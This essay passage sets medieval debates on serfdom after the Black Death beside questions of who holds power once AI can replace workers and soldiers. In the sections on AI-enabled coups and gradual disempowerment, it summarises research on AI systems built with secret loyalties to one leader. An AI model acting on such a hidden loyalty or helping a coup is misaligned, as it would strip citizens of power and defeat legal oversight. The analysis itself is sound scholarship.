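In *Population and Class Relations in Feudal Society* (1985), Postan and his fellow historian John Hatcher objected that Brenner had made his task easy by misrepresenting them. They said they had never claimed that population determined everything, and had not ignored class or the exploitation of unfree peasants. Their reply covered only western Europe, mainly England, so it did not address the contrast with eastern Europe on which much of Brenner's case depends.

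Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie, a historian of rural France whom Brenner had also criticised, made a similar complaint in *A Reply to Robert Brenner* (1985). He wrote that his population model already included landowners, farmers and labourers as social groups, and that Brenner had overlooked Wilhelm Abel's research on Germany, which supported the model. He also accused Brenner of treating the class that takes the economic surplus as automatically the ruling class. This last objection matters for AI because the owners of machines could collect most of a country's income without governing it, and whether they would come to govern it is disputed.

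Brenner's answer, *The Agrarian Roots of European Capitalism* (1985), argues that population and trade affected incomes and growth, but only in combination with a particular system of property and balance of power between classes. The same trend could therefore be an opportunity for peasants in one place and a danger in another. This position is easier to defend than the claim that population hardly mattered. It also narrows the disagreement with Postan and Hatcher, who accepted that class mattered, to how much each factor mattered.

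### Organised villages that served the lords

Later research has challenged Brenner's picture of weak eastern villages. The economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie studied Frýdlant, a Bohemian estate with 38 villages and two small towns. She argues in *Village Community and Village Headman in Early Modern Bohemia* that laws and estate ordinances are poor evidence, because they record how lords wanted villages to behave. She relied instead on documents from daily dealings between serfs, village officers and the lord's officials.

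In *Vesnická obec a tzv. "druhé novolnictví" v raně novověkých Čechách*, a related article on the estate between 1583 and 1692, Ogilvie finds that serfdom needed strong village institutions as well as strong lords. The leading villagers worked with the lord to coerce their weaker neighbours. In *Serfdom and social capital in Bohemia and Russia*, Dennison and Ogilvie (2007) reach a similar conclusion about both countries. Serf communities had shared norms, good information about their members and ways to punish them collectively. Village elites used these to help lords collect taxes, regulate land and control marriage and households.

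According to Broadstreet's *Serfdom, the State, and the Problem of Enforcement*, when the Russian state threatened to fine landlords whose serfs begged or wandered, landlords passed the burden on by making demands of the village communes. In Bohemia, landlords broke up households headed by women because they thought these households likely to fall behind on payments. Ogilvie and Edwards, in *Women and the 'Second Serfdom'*, find that village communities and other serfs used the landlords' power to their own advantage.

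The Bohemian evidence mostly comes from a period when serfdom was already tightening, so we cannot tell from it whether villages had been more independent earlier. But it does show that organisation alone is not enough to protect ordinary people, who also need some control over whoever runs the organisation. A trade union or political party could keep its offices and members through broad automation while its leaders made deals with the owners of the machines.

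### Small differences before the shock

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make a more general version of the argument in *Why Nations Fail*. They call the Black Death a "critical juncture", an event that upsets the existing balance in a society and can sharply change its direction. Such an event can lead to inclusive institutions, which spread political power and economic opportunity widely, or strengthen extractive ones, which let a small group live off everyone else. After the plague, England moved towards inclusive institutions and eastern Europe towards extractive ones. According to LitCharts' guide to the book, they diverged because England was already slightly more inclusive before the plague, and the shock magnified that small advantage.

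Brenner describes deep differences between rural societies, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson need only slight ones. That makes their account easier to apply but harder to test. Any two countries differ in dozens of small ways, and a historian who knows the outcome can always find one that seems to explain it. In a fair test, researchers would name the important difference before the shock.

If this view is right, two democracies that look much alike today could differ greatly in how much political power ordinary people have after broad automation, perhaps because one had slightly more independent courts or slightly stricter rules on political donations. Reforms would then be most effective if made before that automation.

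### Votes without jobs

The institutional case about AI starts from the fact that people who lose their jobs keep the right to vote. In the nineteenth century, many states denied the vote to people who received poor relief. Such a rule would disqualify most of the population if machines did most of the work, but democracies have since dropped these rules.

Voters can use the law to redirect income that no longer reaches them as wages. Suppose an economy produces $100 and pays workers $60. Automation doubles output to $200 but cuts the labour share to 10%, so wages fall to $20 and owners receive $180. A 25% tax on the owners' income would raise $45, and if the government paid it all to workers, they would have $65, slightly more than before. A public fund that owned a quarter of the capital could pay out the same amount as dividends. This example assumes that owners would not move their capital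 abroad or produce less, but it shows that a falling labour share need not make people poorer if they can still change the law.

Proposals for a new social contract for advanced AI depend on this reasoning. Their supporters argue that concentrated wealth and lost tax revenue would result from economic rules that societies have chosen, and that governments could choose different rules on taxation, redistribution and the running of companies. Some describe the present contract as a centuries-old bargain in which people exchange work for income, security and a stake in the economy. Critics point out that slavery in the United States lasted until the 1860s and that employers used violence against unions well into the twentieth century. This history supports the institutional view, because labour was valuable throughout, but what workers received for it depended heavily on their legal status and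 freedom to organise.

Institutions might also have time to adapt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They see existing institutions as an important source of stability, but think they need serious reform. However, legislatures and courts are organisations too. If companies are slow to adopt AI because organisations change slowly, governments may be just as slow to reform taxes and property law, and the delay would help only if they used it to make those reforms.

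People who can vote will not necessarily vote for redistribution. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Those who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry tended to be more pessimistic about politics and more likely to see the system as "rigged". This pattern was strongest among people who valued their work for its purpose, company or status rather than mainly for the pay. The survey cannot show which attitude caused the other, but its results fit earlier research that Jacobs reviews. That research links automation to support for anti-establishment parties of the right, even where governments compensate workers who lose out. Voters who feel they have lost their place in society may not see larger government payments as the remedy.

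### What parliaments have discussed so far

Elected legislatures would be better able to protect people from a collapse in the value of labour if they acted before most people had lost their economic leverage. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) provides the best available evidence on how legislatures have begun to respond. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches between January 2023 and April 2026 from 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and much of Europe.

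Chueri and Törnberg first searched in many languages for words related to AI and automation, which produced 19,411 speeches. They then used a language model to identify the 5,317 that connected AI with work. The model also classified whether the speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity and what action the speaker favoured, without information about the speaker's party. Chueri and Törnberg checked the results against human coding. On the main sample of 538 speeches, the model's labels matched the human coding about 98% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work, but the model was less accurate at classifying the proposed responses.

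The responses divided as follows:

| Response | Share of mentions | Typical proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting adoption and investment | 55.2% | infrastructure, support for firms, national AI strategies |
| Regulating or restricting AI | 21.8% | workplace safeguards, limits on surveillance, moratoria |
| Training | 20.6% | reskilling, AI literacy |
| Compensation | 2.3% | unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income |

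Legislators have therefore started to debate AI and work before its effects are settled, but most of their proposals would speed up adoption or help workers adjust to it. Even the figure for regulation overstates their attention to job losses. The largest share of regulatory responses concerned copyright and the protection of creative industries and the media. Safeguards against displacement made up about 27% of them, or roughly 6% of all responses. Chueri and Törnberg found only 125 mentions of compensation to sort by topic. Nearly all of these concerned familiar welfare payments or shorter working hours, and very few concerned schemes to share productivity gains.

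Parties differed widely. Radical-left parties called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten of their speeches that took a clear position, and they were the only group that clearly favoured regulating AI over promoting it. Conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats mostly saw AI as an opportunity. So did the radical right, although workers exposed to automation have been more likely than others to vote for radical-right parties. Social democrats, historically the party of organised labour, were evenly split on whether AI threatened work but leaned toward promoting its adoption. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition.

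Some of this may be less worrying than it looks. Most rich countries already have unemployment insurance and pensions, which will pay out whether or not politicians give speeches about them, and there is little demand for compensation before many people have lost anything. Chueri and Törnberg also point out that speeches are not laws. The subject still takes up a small share of all speeches, though it grew from about 0.2% in 2023 to just under 0.6% in early 2026. Yet voters can choose only among the policies that parties offer, and so far few parties are offering a share of the income from machines.

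### Why would the powerful obey?

The main objection to the institutional view is that institutions may themselves depend on citizens' leverage. Suppose a legislature taxes the owners of AI. The owners pay because a court could seize their assets if they refused. The court relies on the police, who obey their commanders, who obey the elected government. Citing another law doesn't explain why the commanders obey, because it leaves open why anyone would enforce that law. If they obey because citizens could otherwise strike, withhold taxes or refuse to serve, the rules work only while people's labour matters, and the institutional view reduces to the value-of-labour view.

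Brenner's own argument has this problem. He writes that force guarantees property relations "in the last analysis", which suggests that village charters lasted only because lords could not or would not revoke them. His explanation of the French crown's policy has the same problem, since the king's protection depended on what peasants could pay.

Economic conditions can also change how harsh an institution is. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion*, compared 11,670 villages in Bohemia in 1757, all under the same general system of serfdom. Lords extracted more forced labour where there was more land per household, and workers were therefore scarcer. This supports the objection that economic conditions shape institutions, but not the idea that people gain freedom as their labour becomes more valuable, because coercion was greater where workers were scarcer.

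A modern version of the objection comes from *Democracy and Work* (2025), in which the legal scholars Alan Bogg and Cynthia Estlund argue that independent unions, collective bargaining and the right to strike helped to sustain political democracy in twentieth-century Europe and North America. Unions have since declined to 6% of private-sector workers in the United States and 12% in Britain. Bogg and Estlund think that this has increased inequality and perhaps helped ethno-nationalist politics. But the decline began in the 1970s, and both countries still hold elections that change who governs. Workers can evidently lose much of their organised leverage without losing the vote, at least for half a century. Nobody has seen whether the vote would survive if their labour were no longer needed at all.

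### How rules can hold without leverage

The chain of enforcement could end in what officials expect of one another rather than in citizens' leverage. Suppose a defeated president asks an official to help him stay in office. If the plot succeeds, she gains something worth 10 to her. If it fails, she goes to prison, which she counts as a loss of 50. Helping is worth the risk only if she thinks the plot's chance of success is greater than five in six. The plot needs many officials, and each makes the same calculation. If they all expect the others to refuse, they will all refuse, and the plot will fail as they expected.

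In this example, the constitution works because everyone can use it to predict when others will refuse to cooperate. No single official has to be brave, and nobody has to go on strike. Being the first to break the rules is dangerous even when many people privately want them broken. Businesses can face the same danger. If a company openly defies a court, banks and customers may avoid it because they expect the court to win.

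Habit also helps, because it does not occur to most officials to ignore an election result. Institutions that people are used to can outlive their original purpose. Broadstreet's *Property Rights, Serfdom, and Institutional Divergence* describes how courts and property rules that existed under serfdom helped peasants become free tenants or small landowners. Serfdom also did not return to England when the population recovered in the sixteenth century and labour became cheaper again.

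But expectations can break down suddenly. If officials begin to think that others will join the plot, each has a reason to join early to avoid being on the losing side. Jacobs's finding about people who regard the system as rigged is worrying because rules are easier to break when fewer people expect anyone to defend them. Labour could also matter indirectly, since the threat of a general strike may be one reason officials expect a plot to fail. Without that threat, they might be less sure it would.

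AI could weaken this protection even if nobody's habits changed. A president who needs ten thousand officials to carry out an illegal order has to convince most of them that the others will obey. If AI systems could do the work of all but fifty of those officials, the president would have far fewer people to persuade.

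## The view that control of force decides

Courts, elections and property rights all depend on people who will use force to uphold them. On this view, control of soldiers and police matters more than wages or constitutions, because whoever has it can change everything else. AI would threaten ordinary people mainly by replacing soldiers and police, which could happen while most people still had jobs. People could also lose their jobs and keep their power, as long as rulers still needed humans to enforce their orders.

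### Failed revolts and the end of English serfdom

The great peasant revolts seem at first to confirm this view. In late May 1358, peasants north of Paris began burning nobles' houses and killing the families inside, in a rising known as the Jacquerie. The king was a prisoner in England, and the peasants blamed the nobility for failing to protect them from war. Their leader, Guillaume Cale, raised an army of several thousand. Charles of Navarre, who led the nobles, invited him to talks, seized him and routed his followers. The rising lasted about two weeks, and the nobles killed thousands more in reprisals.

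The English rebels of 1381 got further. They entered London in June, killed the chancellor and the treasurer, and obtained a promise from the fourteen-year-old Richard II to abolish serfdom. The next day the king's party killed their leader, Wat Tyler. Richard sent armed men into the counties and withdrew the promise within three weeks, and Parliament backed him that autumn.

The German Peasants' War of 1524–25 was far larger. Rebels across southern and central Germany demanded an end to serfdom, lighter dues and the right to choose their own priests. At Frankenhausen in May 1525, princes with cavalry and cannon killed several thousand of them and lost very few of their own men. Perhaps 100,000 people died in the whole war.

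English lords could defeat an army of rebels in a few weeks, but that was not enough to preserve serfdom, which had almost vanished by about 1500. They also had to find each runaway, bring him back and make him work, year after year, while neighbouring lords offered him better terms. They could not do that alone, and the crown declined to do it for them.

This refutes the simple version of the claim, in which the side that wins the fighting gets its way. A more plausible version is that force decides when it takes few enough resources to use every day. Medieval lords lacked the resources to watch every villager, but a government with AI surveillance might be able to watch every citizen.

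The defeated rebels may also have achieved something. Munro gives fear of another rising as one reason the English crown was reluctant to help the lords. A poll tax had set off the 1381 revolt, and Parliament levied no more of them for the rest of the century. After the German war, some lords, including the prince-abbot of Kempten, signed treaties that eased the burdens of serfdom. Catalan peasants, who had the crown as an ally, won outright. But English lords were also short of tenants throughout this period, so we cannot tell from the English case how much of the peasants' gain came from fear and how much from the value of their labour.

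### Would anyone keep power?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without anyone intending it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts that this would happen to everyone. His *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with their paper. He thinks that if AI were not misaligned, meaning that it did not pursue aims its users would reject, a few people would probably hold most of the power.

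Davidson first argues that if machines do all the work, wages disappear, but the income still goes to whoever owns the machines. The owners would be human, though only a small fraction of humanity, and they could have AI systems invest their money. If AI systems somehow earned incomes of their own, governments could tax those.

Davidson takes a similar view of politics. He accepts that citizens would lose power because states would have less reason to look after people whose work they no longer needed. But he sees no reason why presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power too. They could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on a way to prevent it. He guesses that a world where everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe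 caused by misaligned AI.

One reply is that formal authority can become empty. Britain's tax office still collects money in the King's name, but the King has no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. AI systems might similarly serve the presidency as an institution and leave the president with little to decide. However, Charles I fought a civil war to keep his power and was executed, and James II fled from an invading army. This suggests that powerful people tend to notice when they are losing control and fight to keep it, which supports Davidson.

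Ordinary people end up in much the same position under both accounts, but the accounts differ on who would want to prevent it. If everyone were losing power, presidents and billionaires would have as much reason as anyone to look for a remedy, whereas a few people who were gaining power would have reason to block one. Davidson suggests that society can deal with a gradual loss of power as it emerges, because people will understand the problem better by then. That optimism fits a loss of power by everyone, which he finds unlikely, better than a slow concentration of power, which he expects, because the people who gain from concentration become better placed to resist a remedy each year.

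### Seizing a state without persuading soldiers

Davidson worries more about people who set out to take power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), he, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize a state. Anyone who tries this today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and each of them can refuse, delay or warn others. AI systems that did the work of these soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle.

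South Korea showed how much soldiers' reluctance can matter. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, whereas machines that obeyed only the president would have carried out his orders without delay. Enough legislators got into the building to vote the decree down by 190 to 0, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

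Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could remove this protection. Leaders could insist on AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. People involved in building a system could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep after an army or a ministry adopted it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI so capable that nobody else could match its planning. The people best placed to do these things are heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies.

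If such a coup came while the economy still needed workers, they could strike against it. In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, and the regular army refused to fire on them. The elected government fled, but millions of workers went on strike, many civil servants refused Kapp's orders, and he gave up after four days. Essential workers can therefore protect a constitution even when the army will not. The danger would be greatest once both workers and soldiers had become replaceable.

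Replacing soldiers with machines also leaves open whom the machines will obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers and governments design AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that several independent bodies check that the systems do so. A machine that reliably refused illegal orders might defend a constitution better than a frightened young soldier. But someone has to write these rules and inspect the machines before an army depends on them. Legislatures and courts could have more say than generals at that stage, so control of force depends partly on institutions.

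### What people gained from mass armies

If people are safer when rulers need them to fight, they should have gained rights and benefits as armies grew. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage trace when states needed large numbers of soldiers in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012). They collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000 and analysed the 443 cases in which one of these countries was at war in a given year.

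Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it marched through, so an army of several million men would soon have starved. Trains could carry food, weapons and reinforcements. Onorato and colleagues date the change to 1859, when France first made major military use of railways. After that year, the great powers' wartime armies were on average about two million men larger. The share of the population in uniform more than doubled, rising by about two percentage points from an average of less than 2% in earlier centuries. The French Revolution of 1789, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army, had no clear effect across the great powers as a group.

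States also began to conscript people they had previously excused. Through much of the nineteenth century, wealthier men in many countries could avoid service, often by paying for a substitute. Austria ended this in 1868 and Russia in 1874. France let some groups escape service until 1905.

After about 1970, when guided missiles allowed states to strike accurately from a distance, the share of people in uniform fell back to roughly what it had been before railways. This part of the evidence is weaker because the great powers have fought few wars since then, and guided missiles were only one of several kinds of weapon, including nuclear ones, that they developed to strike from a distance. Still, it suggests that technology had made mass armies less useful long before robot soldiers were possible.

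Taxes on the rich rose and fell at roughly the same time as mass armies. In *Taxing the Rich* (2015), Scheve and Stasavage compiled top income tax rates in twenty countries from 1800 to 2013. A war that mobilised a large part of the population was associated with a rise of 15 to 17 percentage points in the top rate, depending on the statistical method. Giving all men the vote was not associated with higher taxes on the rich. They report a similar result for inheritance taxes in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012).

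Scheve and Stasavage think this happened because people wanted the rich to make a sacrifice comparable to that of the men at the front. In Canada, for example, the finance minister rejected an income tax as late as April 1917. The government announced conscription in May, unions and the left called for the "conscription of wealth", and in July the government introduced an income tax. In Britain, between 1913 and 1918, the tax burden rose from 5.4% to 9.9% on an income of £100 and from 8.0% to 42.5% on an income of £10,000. Governments needed money, but Scheve and Stasavage find that the countries most desperate for money were not the ones that taxed the rich.

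Their results also suggest that elections mattered. In one of their models, mobilising for war raised the top rate by about 24 points in countries with competitive elections and by only about 1 point elsewhere. In the other model, the increases were about 16 and 11 points, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Most of this evidence comes from two world wars, so there are fewer independent cases than the number of countries suggests. Using data on up to eighteen countries, Dorr and Shin (2020) find in *War, inequality, and taxation* that mass war raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent the increase. The owners of very productive AI would have such resources.

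### Conscription and the vote

Higher taxes on the rich are a benefit, but they are not a political right. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, studied whether conscription helped men win the vote. They took countries from 1817 onwards that had not yet enfranchised all men, which gave them 1,371 yearly observations and 47 extensions of the vote to new economic classes. They then estimated the chance of an extension in a given year, allowing for income, urbanisation, inequality and dependence on oil and minerals:

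| | At peace | At war |
|---|---|---|
| Without conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| With conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

If these chances stayed the same each year, a four-year war would give men in a country with conscription about a 40% chance of an extension of the vote, against 6% in a country without it. Conscription made no clear difference in peacetime. It also had no effect on votes for women, who were hardly ever conscripted, which makes it less likely that a general trend towards reform explains the result.

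This pattern may have arisen because governments granted the vote in exchange for the risks they asked men to take, or because they feared that armed men would turn on them. Ingesson and colleagues argue that fear should have produced wider democratic reforms, especially just after a war, when soldiers came home. They found no such effect, so they favour the exchange explanation. Aidt and Jensen (2014) give more weight to the threat of revolution, though they also find some evidence that war led to suffrage reform.

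If Ingesson and colleagues are right, their finding counts against the view that control of force decides. The men apparently won the vote more because the state needed them to do a dangerous job than because they could use their weapons against it. This is closer to the value-of-labour view, with fighting as the valuable work. Under either explanation, autonomous weapons would tend to erode ordinary people's political power, because a government that had them would need fewer people to fight and would face fewer armed citizens.

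The same study gives little reason to think that conscription protects an existing democracy. Countries with conscript armies were no less likely to suffer coups than other countries. Argentina had conscription when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Greece had it during the coup of 1967, and Turkey during those of 1960, 1971 and 1980. In Chile, conscripts helped carry out the coup of 1973. Ingesson and colleagues suggest that conscripts may not oppose a coup and would struggle to organise a refusal if they did. Professional officers run conscript armies, so the officers' loyalties probably matter more than how the army finds its recruits.

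Autocracies have also conscripted people for generations without giving them much say in government. Russia had conscription from 1721, according to Onorato and colleagues' data, but its first elected national parliament did not meet until 1906. The Soviet Union later conscripted millions of men while allowing no competitive elections. China has had conscription since 1953. An army of ordinary people gives them leverage only if they can refuse to serve or agree among themselves to disobey, and a harsh enough government can make both very dangerous.

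### When soldiers change sides

Armies can still abandon a ruler. Cebul and Grewal (2022) observe in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* that the outcome of peaceful campaigns against repressive governments often depends on whether the military defends the ruler or sides with the people.

Rulers try to choose soldiers who will stay loyal. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the rulers of Bahrain and Syria had armies led largely by members of their own religious group, and those armies mostly stood by them. Tunisia's president had neglected his army and relied on the police, and the army did not save him. A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would be taking this strategy further, because he would need only a few loyal people to control the machines.

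Many activists and scholars have believed that peaceful protest makes soldiers more likely to defect, because they are more reluctant to shoot people who pose no threat to them. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) describes the evidence for this as limited and mixed, partly because earlier studies grouped together different kinds of disloyalty. A soldier who deserts, a unit that stays in barracks and a general who joins the opposition have very different effects on a ruler.

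In their influential book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan make the broader claim that peaceful campaigns succeed far more often than violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the cross-national evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and found the estimates unstable. They conclude that the evidence provides no clear basis for believing that peaceful campaigns have a large advantage, but they do not find that peaceful protest backfires.

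Mass protest has also been failing more often. *Nonviolent Action Lab*, from Harvard's Ash Center, reports that about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010 have been defeated. Most of these governments relied on human soldiers and police, so rulers can evidently keep their forces loyal without replacing them with machines. The figure also counts against the idea that people's power follows the value of their labour, since nothing like broad automation had happened in these countries. But it does not explain why the movements failed. Governments may have become better at surveillance, or protesters may have organised too quickly to build lasting support.

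A successful defection does not always lead to democracy, either. The Egyptian army let President Hosni Mubarak fall in 2011 and then took charge of the transition. Neu (2018) recounts that it took over legislative powers, influenced the new constitution, and in 2013 removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. The army used the protesters' dependence on it to protect its own interests.

### How much force still depends on people

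In 2026, armies and police forces still depend overwhelmingly on people. The war in Ukraine is the best test so far of whether machines can replace soldiers. Drones cause a large share of the casualties there, but people build, launch and repair them, and infantry still have to hold ground. Ukraine was so short of soldiers in 2024 that it lowered the minimum draft age for men from 27 to 25. Other European governments have also been trying to recruit more people. Germany's parliament voted in December 2025 for a new system of military service, intended to help raise the number of active soldiers from roughly 180,000 to 260,000. Croatia's parliament voted the same year to bring back conscription.

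Policing may depend on people for longer than war does. A drone can destroy a tank, but someone has to search a house, question a witness or clear a street without killing anyone. But AI already helps police find people, so each officer can do more. In 2019, Moscow police arrested Nikolai Glukhin after he carried a cardboard figure of a jailed protester on the metro. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the police had probably used facial recognition to identify and locate him. A government that can find protesters one at a time may never need to order soldiers to fire on a crowd, the kind of order they are most likely to refuse.

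Governments have agreed to little that would stop them from replacing soldiers with machines. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons. Neither step created binding law. A 2023 American military directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve every attack.

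These efforts mainly concern wars. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that applies to armed conflicts but not to riots and other internal disturbances. A new agreement under that treaty might therefore do nothing about a government that used such weapons against its own protesters.

Even a strict rule that a human must approve each use of force would prevent machines from attacking on their own but still allow one general to approve a thousand attacks. Soldiers protect ordinary people from their rulers when many soldiers have to agree to an order, and no international agreement sets a minimum number of people who must agree.

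## Why plague losses led to opposite laws in East and West

Brenner's comparison of East and West counts against the population argument only if the plague killed a similar share of people in both, and historians now dispute that it did.

### Did the East lose as many people?

In 2023 the political scientist Peters, in *Government Finance and Imposition of Serfdom after the Black Death*, argued that death rates were similar across Europe. Her estimates include these:

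| Place | Share who died |
|---|---|
| England | 62.5% |
| France | 60% |
| Spain | 60–65% |
| Florence | 60% |
| Norway | 62.5–64% |
| Sweden and Denmark | 33–50% |
| Hanseatic towns in Germany | 50% |
| Town councillors in Lüneburg | 36% |
| Town councillors in Wismar | 42% |
| Town councillors in Reval (now Tallinn) | 27% |

Wismar and Reval are the only places she names in the lands east of the Elbe where lords later imposed serfdom, and her figures for both cover only town councillors. She has no estimate for Poland, Bohemia, Hungary or Russia. Every figure above 50% comes from one historian, Ole Benedictow, who puts the toll for the whole continent at around 65%. The lower figures come from an older book by Wilhelm Abel. Peters warns that older studies relied on records of the wealthy and missed many deaths among the poor. The gap between West and East in the table may therefore reflect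 differences in how the historians made their estimates rather than in how many people died, so we can't tell from the table whether the losses were alike.

Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*, tried to make up for the missing records by studying pollen. Medieval farming needed many workers. If half the farmers in a region had died, grain fields would have shrunk and trees would have spread over the abandoned land. Pollen from these plants settled in lakes and bogs, in layers that scientists can date. The team gathered 1,634 samples from 261 sites, grouped them into 21 regions, and compared the century before the plague with the century after it.

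Grain pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. In much of central and eastern Europe, farming carried on or expanded. The researchers reported in an article for the vaccine alliance Gavi that cultivation increased in Poland and the Baltic countries and that Czechia had no discernible decline. In the West, though, farming also grew in Ireland and central Spain, and it held steady in Catalonia, where lords and peasants fought over serfdom for a century.

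The evidence is most detailed for Poland. Guzowski's *Did the Black Death reach the Kingdom of Poland* shows that the two chronicles historians usually cite for the plague there copied their descriptions from accounts of Avignon. Most dioceses' payments of Peter's Pence, a tax that every Polish adult owed the pope, stayed steady through the plague years. By then the collectors had fixed a flat sum for many parishes, so steady totals do not prove that the taxpayers survived. But if half of them had died, the survivors would have had to pay double, and the rate stayed at one small coin per adult. Landowners and the king also founded 132 towns in the two main provinces between 1351 and 1370, compared with 87 in the previous eighteen years.

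Guzowski's most persuasive argument against the plague having killed half of Poland's population is based on growth rates. The three main regions of Poland had about 1.25 million people around 1340 and 3.1 million around 1580, which implies growth of 0.38% a year. If half the population had died around 1350, it would have had to grow by more than 0.6% a year for over two centuries, which he considers unrealistic. The argument is weaker against a smaller loss. If a quarter had died, growth of roughly 0.5% a year would have been enough. That is high for so long a period, but several European countries grew faster for much of the sixteenth century.

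The pollen comparison also doesn't rule out a moderate loss. A country growing by 0.4% a year could lose a quarter of its people in 1350 and still have a larger average population over the following century than over the previous one. Izdebski and colleagues got mostly the same results when they compared shorter periods, which counts against such a loss. But their samples are on average 58 years apart, so the shorter comparisons rely on few samples.

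Other historians have raised broader objections to the study. John Aberth, who still believes that about half of Europeans died, suggested to The New York Times (2022) that immigrants could have replaced the dead. Izdebski answered that the recorded migrations were far too small, and asked where so many migrants could have come from if half the population had died everywhere. Curtis (2022), in *Reduction in grain pollen indicates population decline*, argued that a shrinking population does not necessarily mean deaths from the Black Death, because people can also leave a region or die in a later epidemic. This objection applies mainly to the regions where farming contracted, so it does little to show that Poland lost half its people.

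Poland and the Baltic countries therefore probably lost a smaller share of their people than England or central Italy. That conclusion is less certain than the number of studies suggests, because Guzowski helped write the pollen study, which used tax evidence like his to check its method.

### What lighter losses would change

If the East lost far fewer people, Brenner can no longer assume that both halves of Europe suffered the same shock. A follower of Postan could reply that eastern lords never faced the labour shortage that forced western lords to offer better terms, and Brenner would lose his clearest refutation of the population argument.

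A light plague in the East still would not explain why peasants there lost their freedom. Labour had been scarce in the East long before the plague, and rulers had offered settlers from the West good terms, including the right to move and to sell their land. If the plague was light, labour would have remained scarce, so on the population argument peasants should have kept those terms and stayed free.

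Lords in some parts of the East were clearly short of workers. In 1444 the administrator of Dirschau in Prussia wrote to the head of the Teutonic Order, the crusading order that ruled the region, passing on complaints from knights and tenants that grain was cheap and servants demanded too much. The knights and tenants wanted a law forbidding peasants to leave without a letter from their lord, and forbidding other lords to take in peasants who had none. The administrator's letter does not show whether plague, war or migration had caused the shortage.

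Differences in the death rate also do not seem to explain why towns east and west of the Elbe fared so differently, at least near the river. Dittmar and Bosshart (2021), in *Pandemic Shock and Economic Divergence*, compared 343 eastern and 342 western German-speaking towns within 100 kilometres of the Elbe and its tributary the Saale. The two groups had similar exposure to plague and similar building activity before the plague, but diverged afterwards.

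### A delay of more than a century

The first laws to restrict workers after the plague came in the West. England capped wages in 1349, and by 1388 it required workers who moved to carry a letter of permission. Most eastern laws came much later. One of Russia's main restrictions, which Peters dates to 1488, let peasants leave only around St George's Day, after the harvest. Poland began its restrictions in 1496. In 1550 Pomerania forbade peasants to leave even if they had found someone to take over their farms.

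Peters counts 92 cases of a state passing a serfdom law in a given year, all but eight of them after 1500. Laws are an imperfect guide to how peasants lived. Malinowski and Sander-Faes, in *Labour and Forced Labour in Early Modern History (ca. 1500–1800)*, stress that no single act established serfdom anywhere and relations between lords and tenants changed gradually. But evidence from landholding suggests a similar date. Dittmar and Bosshart find that the amount of village land that nobles farmed as estates in eastern Germany was stable for 150 years after the Black Death, then rose in the sixteenth century.

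Peters explains the delay by arguing that labour stayed scarce for centuries because plague kept returning, often with armies. The Thirty Years War of 1618–48 brought the most recorded outbreaks of any period she covers. Her explanation fits some regions better than Poland, where the population more than doubled between 1340 and 1580, so lords were tightening serfdom while the number of workers was growing. A good explanation has to account for what changed around 1500 as well as what happened in 1350.

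### Why a king would agree to serfdom

Peters starts with the nobles' position. Grain prices roughly halved over the century after the plague, while hired labour became more expensive. Landowners across Europe asked their rulers to cap wages or tie peasants to the land, because competition for tenants undermined private agreements. In Russia, however, rich landowners preferred peasants who could move, because they could attract them with loans and lighter duties. The lesser nobles, who could not compete, pressed hardest for serfdom.

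Rulers had several reasons to refuse serfdom. It angered peasants, and even a failed revolt was expensive to put down. It hurt merchants, who needed migrants to work in the towns, where death rates were high. It also slowed economic growth. According to a study of Russia that Peters cites, abolition in the nineteenth century raised agricultural productivity by 16.5% and industrial output by 48%. Above all, serfdom let lords judge peasants, police them and collect their taxes, and kings wanted those powers for themselves.

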